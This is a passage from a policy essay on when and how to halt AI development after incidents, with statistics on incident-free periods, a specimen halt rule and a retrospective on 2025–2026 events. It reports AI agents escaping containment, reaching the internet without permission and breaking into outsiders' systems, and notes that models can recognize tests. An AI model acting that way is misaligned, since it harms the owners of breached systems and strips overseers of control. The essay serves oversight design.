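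Checking compliance would be difficult too. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips. It also warns that unused computing power could accumulate during a long halt and make progress dangerously fast once the agreement ended.

### What has to stop inside a company

The AI Futures Project suggests that during a pause, a company must use all its computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors can check this without judging which experiments are dangerous, and the company keeps its revenue. The rule would suit an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where the danger was in training and internal testing. If a product harmed customers, however, the rule would let it keep running.

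A halt on all AI work would stop the reruns that investigators need and the AI systems that monitor other AI systems. An abrupt stop can also be dangerous. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its engine, which had been powering the air brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. A halt order should therefore list what must keep running, including monitoring, security work and tests for the investigation.

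### Conditions for resuming

An end date is the easiest condition to verify, but it arrives whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. Finke adds that developers who expected a limit to expire could spend the time preparing to speed up. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies when its purpose has been met and it should end entirely. Finke recommends that an international limit on AI last for a fixed period, and that a new organization be created at the start to decide what must be true before work can safely continue.

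Another proposal is to resume work after a period without incidents, but such a period is weak evidence that resuming is safe. If training and internal use have stopped, agents in training cannot escape, so the lack of incidents shows mainly that the company obeyed the order. Released models can still cause incidents, but they may be older and less capable than the models whose development was halted.

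Even with everything running, a quiet period proves little about rare events. Suppose qualifying incidents happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of none in t years is

e^(−λt)

By the usual 95% standard, a clean period of t years rules out only rates above about 3/t a year.

| Time without an incident | Chance of this if the true rate is one a year | Highest yearly rate it leaves open |
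|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 12 |
| 6 months | 61% | 6 |
| 1 year | 37% | 3 |
| 3 years | 5% | 1 |

Six months without a qualifying incident would be more likely than not even if such incidents happened once a year on average. The formula also assumes that someone notices and reports every incident, and that the models stay the same.

Rerunning the original incident could provide evidence in days instead of years. If a repaired model behaves safely in 3,000 independent reruns, the same arithmetic rules out a failure rate above about 0.1% under those conditions. Because models can sometimes recognize a test, testers should also vary the situation and try to make the repairs fail.

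### A specimen rule

The following rule is one way to fill in all seven parts. It uses the graded scale for severity and treats misuse separately. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Kind of event | Harm that nobody instructed a model to cause, including harm from its mistakes; escapes and break-ins that nobody authorized; harm from misuse |
| Severity threshold | Level 1: one death, $10 million in damage, or agents on the internet without permission. Level 2: ten deaths, $100 million, agents breaking into an outsider's systems, or a third level 1 event with the same cause. Level 3: more than 50 deaths, $1 billion, or agents that the developer cannot stop within a day |
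| Standard of attribution | A 25% chance that the model caused the event, to stop one developer for two weeks; more likely than not for anything longer or broader |
| Who reports | The developer and any organization using the model, within three days of having facts that suggest a level 1 event; employees and outside evaluators may report directly |
| Who decides | An independent national board with its own technical staff, within two days for a two-week halt and 30 days for a longer one; courts can review the order while it stays in force |
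| Scope of the halt | Level 1: outside investigators examine the model and work continues. Level 2: the developer stops training and internal use of that model and any at least as capable. Level 3: every developer in the country does so. After misuse, public access to the model and new releases stop instead |
| Condition for resuming | A two-week halt expires unless the board extends it, but the two weeks start only when the developer hands over its logs. After an extension, each developer resumes when outside evaluators have tested its own models and failed to break its repairs; the board must renew the halt every 90 days |

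The 25% standard is appropriate if wrongly failing to halt would do three times as much harm as a mistaken halt. Each developer must pass its own tests before resuming work. This fixes the flaw in the hypothetical hospital rule, which let the whole industry resume once one company had made its repair.

| Event | How the rule classes it | Result | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Misuse, with no known deaths or damage figure | No halt | – |
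| Minab school strike, February 2026 | Level 3 harm, but weak attribution | No halt | – |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Level 1 in May, level 2 in July | An investigation, then a halt at OpenAI | Report due May 29; halt by July 25 |
| Escape of September 20, 2026 | Level 1, or level 2 as a repeat | An investigation, or a second halt at OpenAI | September 25 |

The dates are calculated by assuming that each deadline runs from the day OpenAI's staff had the facts: May 26 for the internet access, July 20 for the break-in, and September 20 for the escape, if they noticed it that day.

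The July order would have come five days after OpenAI's own emergency measures, so it would not have sped up the response, but it would have changed how work resumed. OpenAI decided for itself in August that its largest training run could resume. The specimen rule would have required outsiders to try to break the repairs first, and they might have found the gap that let an agent escape three weeks later.

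The report due in May could have mattered more, because it would have brought in outside investigators about six weeks before the break-in. They could still have missed the importance of the message board, as OpenAI's staff did.

The September result depends on what "the same cause" means. Agents had also reached the internet without permission in May and early July. If the board treated all three events as failures to contain agents, the escape would have triggered a halt. If it blamed a different technical gap each time, it would have ordered only an investigation.

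None of the four events would have stopped every developer. But the rule would probably have applied to Anthropic too, because its models had also attacked outside systems during tests. The company disclosed this on July 30, so a halt could have followed by early August. Anthropic's defense that people had left the internet connection open would not have helped, because a break-in counts under the rule however the agents got online.

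The Minab result is the least secure. The board could not have acted at the 20% chance of causation assumed earlier, but at 30% it could have stopped Anthropic's training for two weeks.
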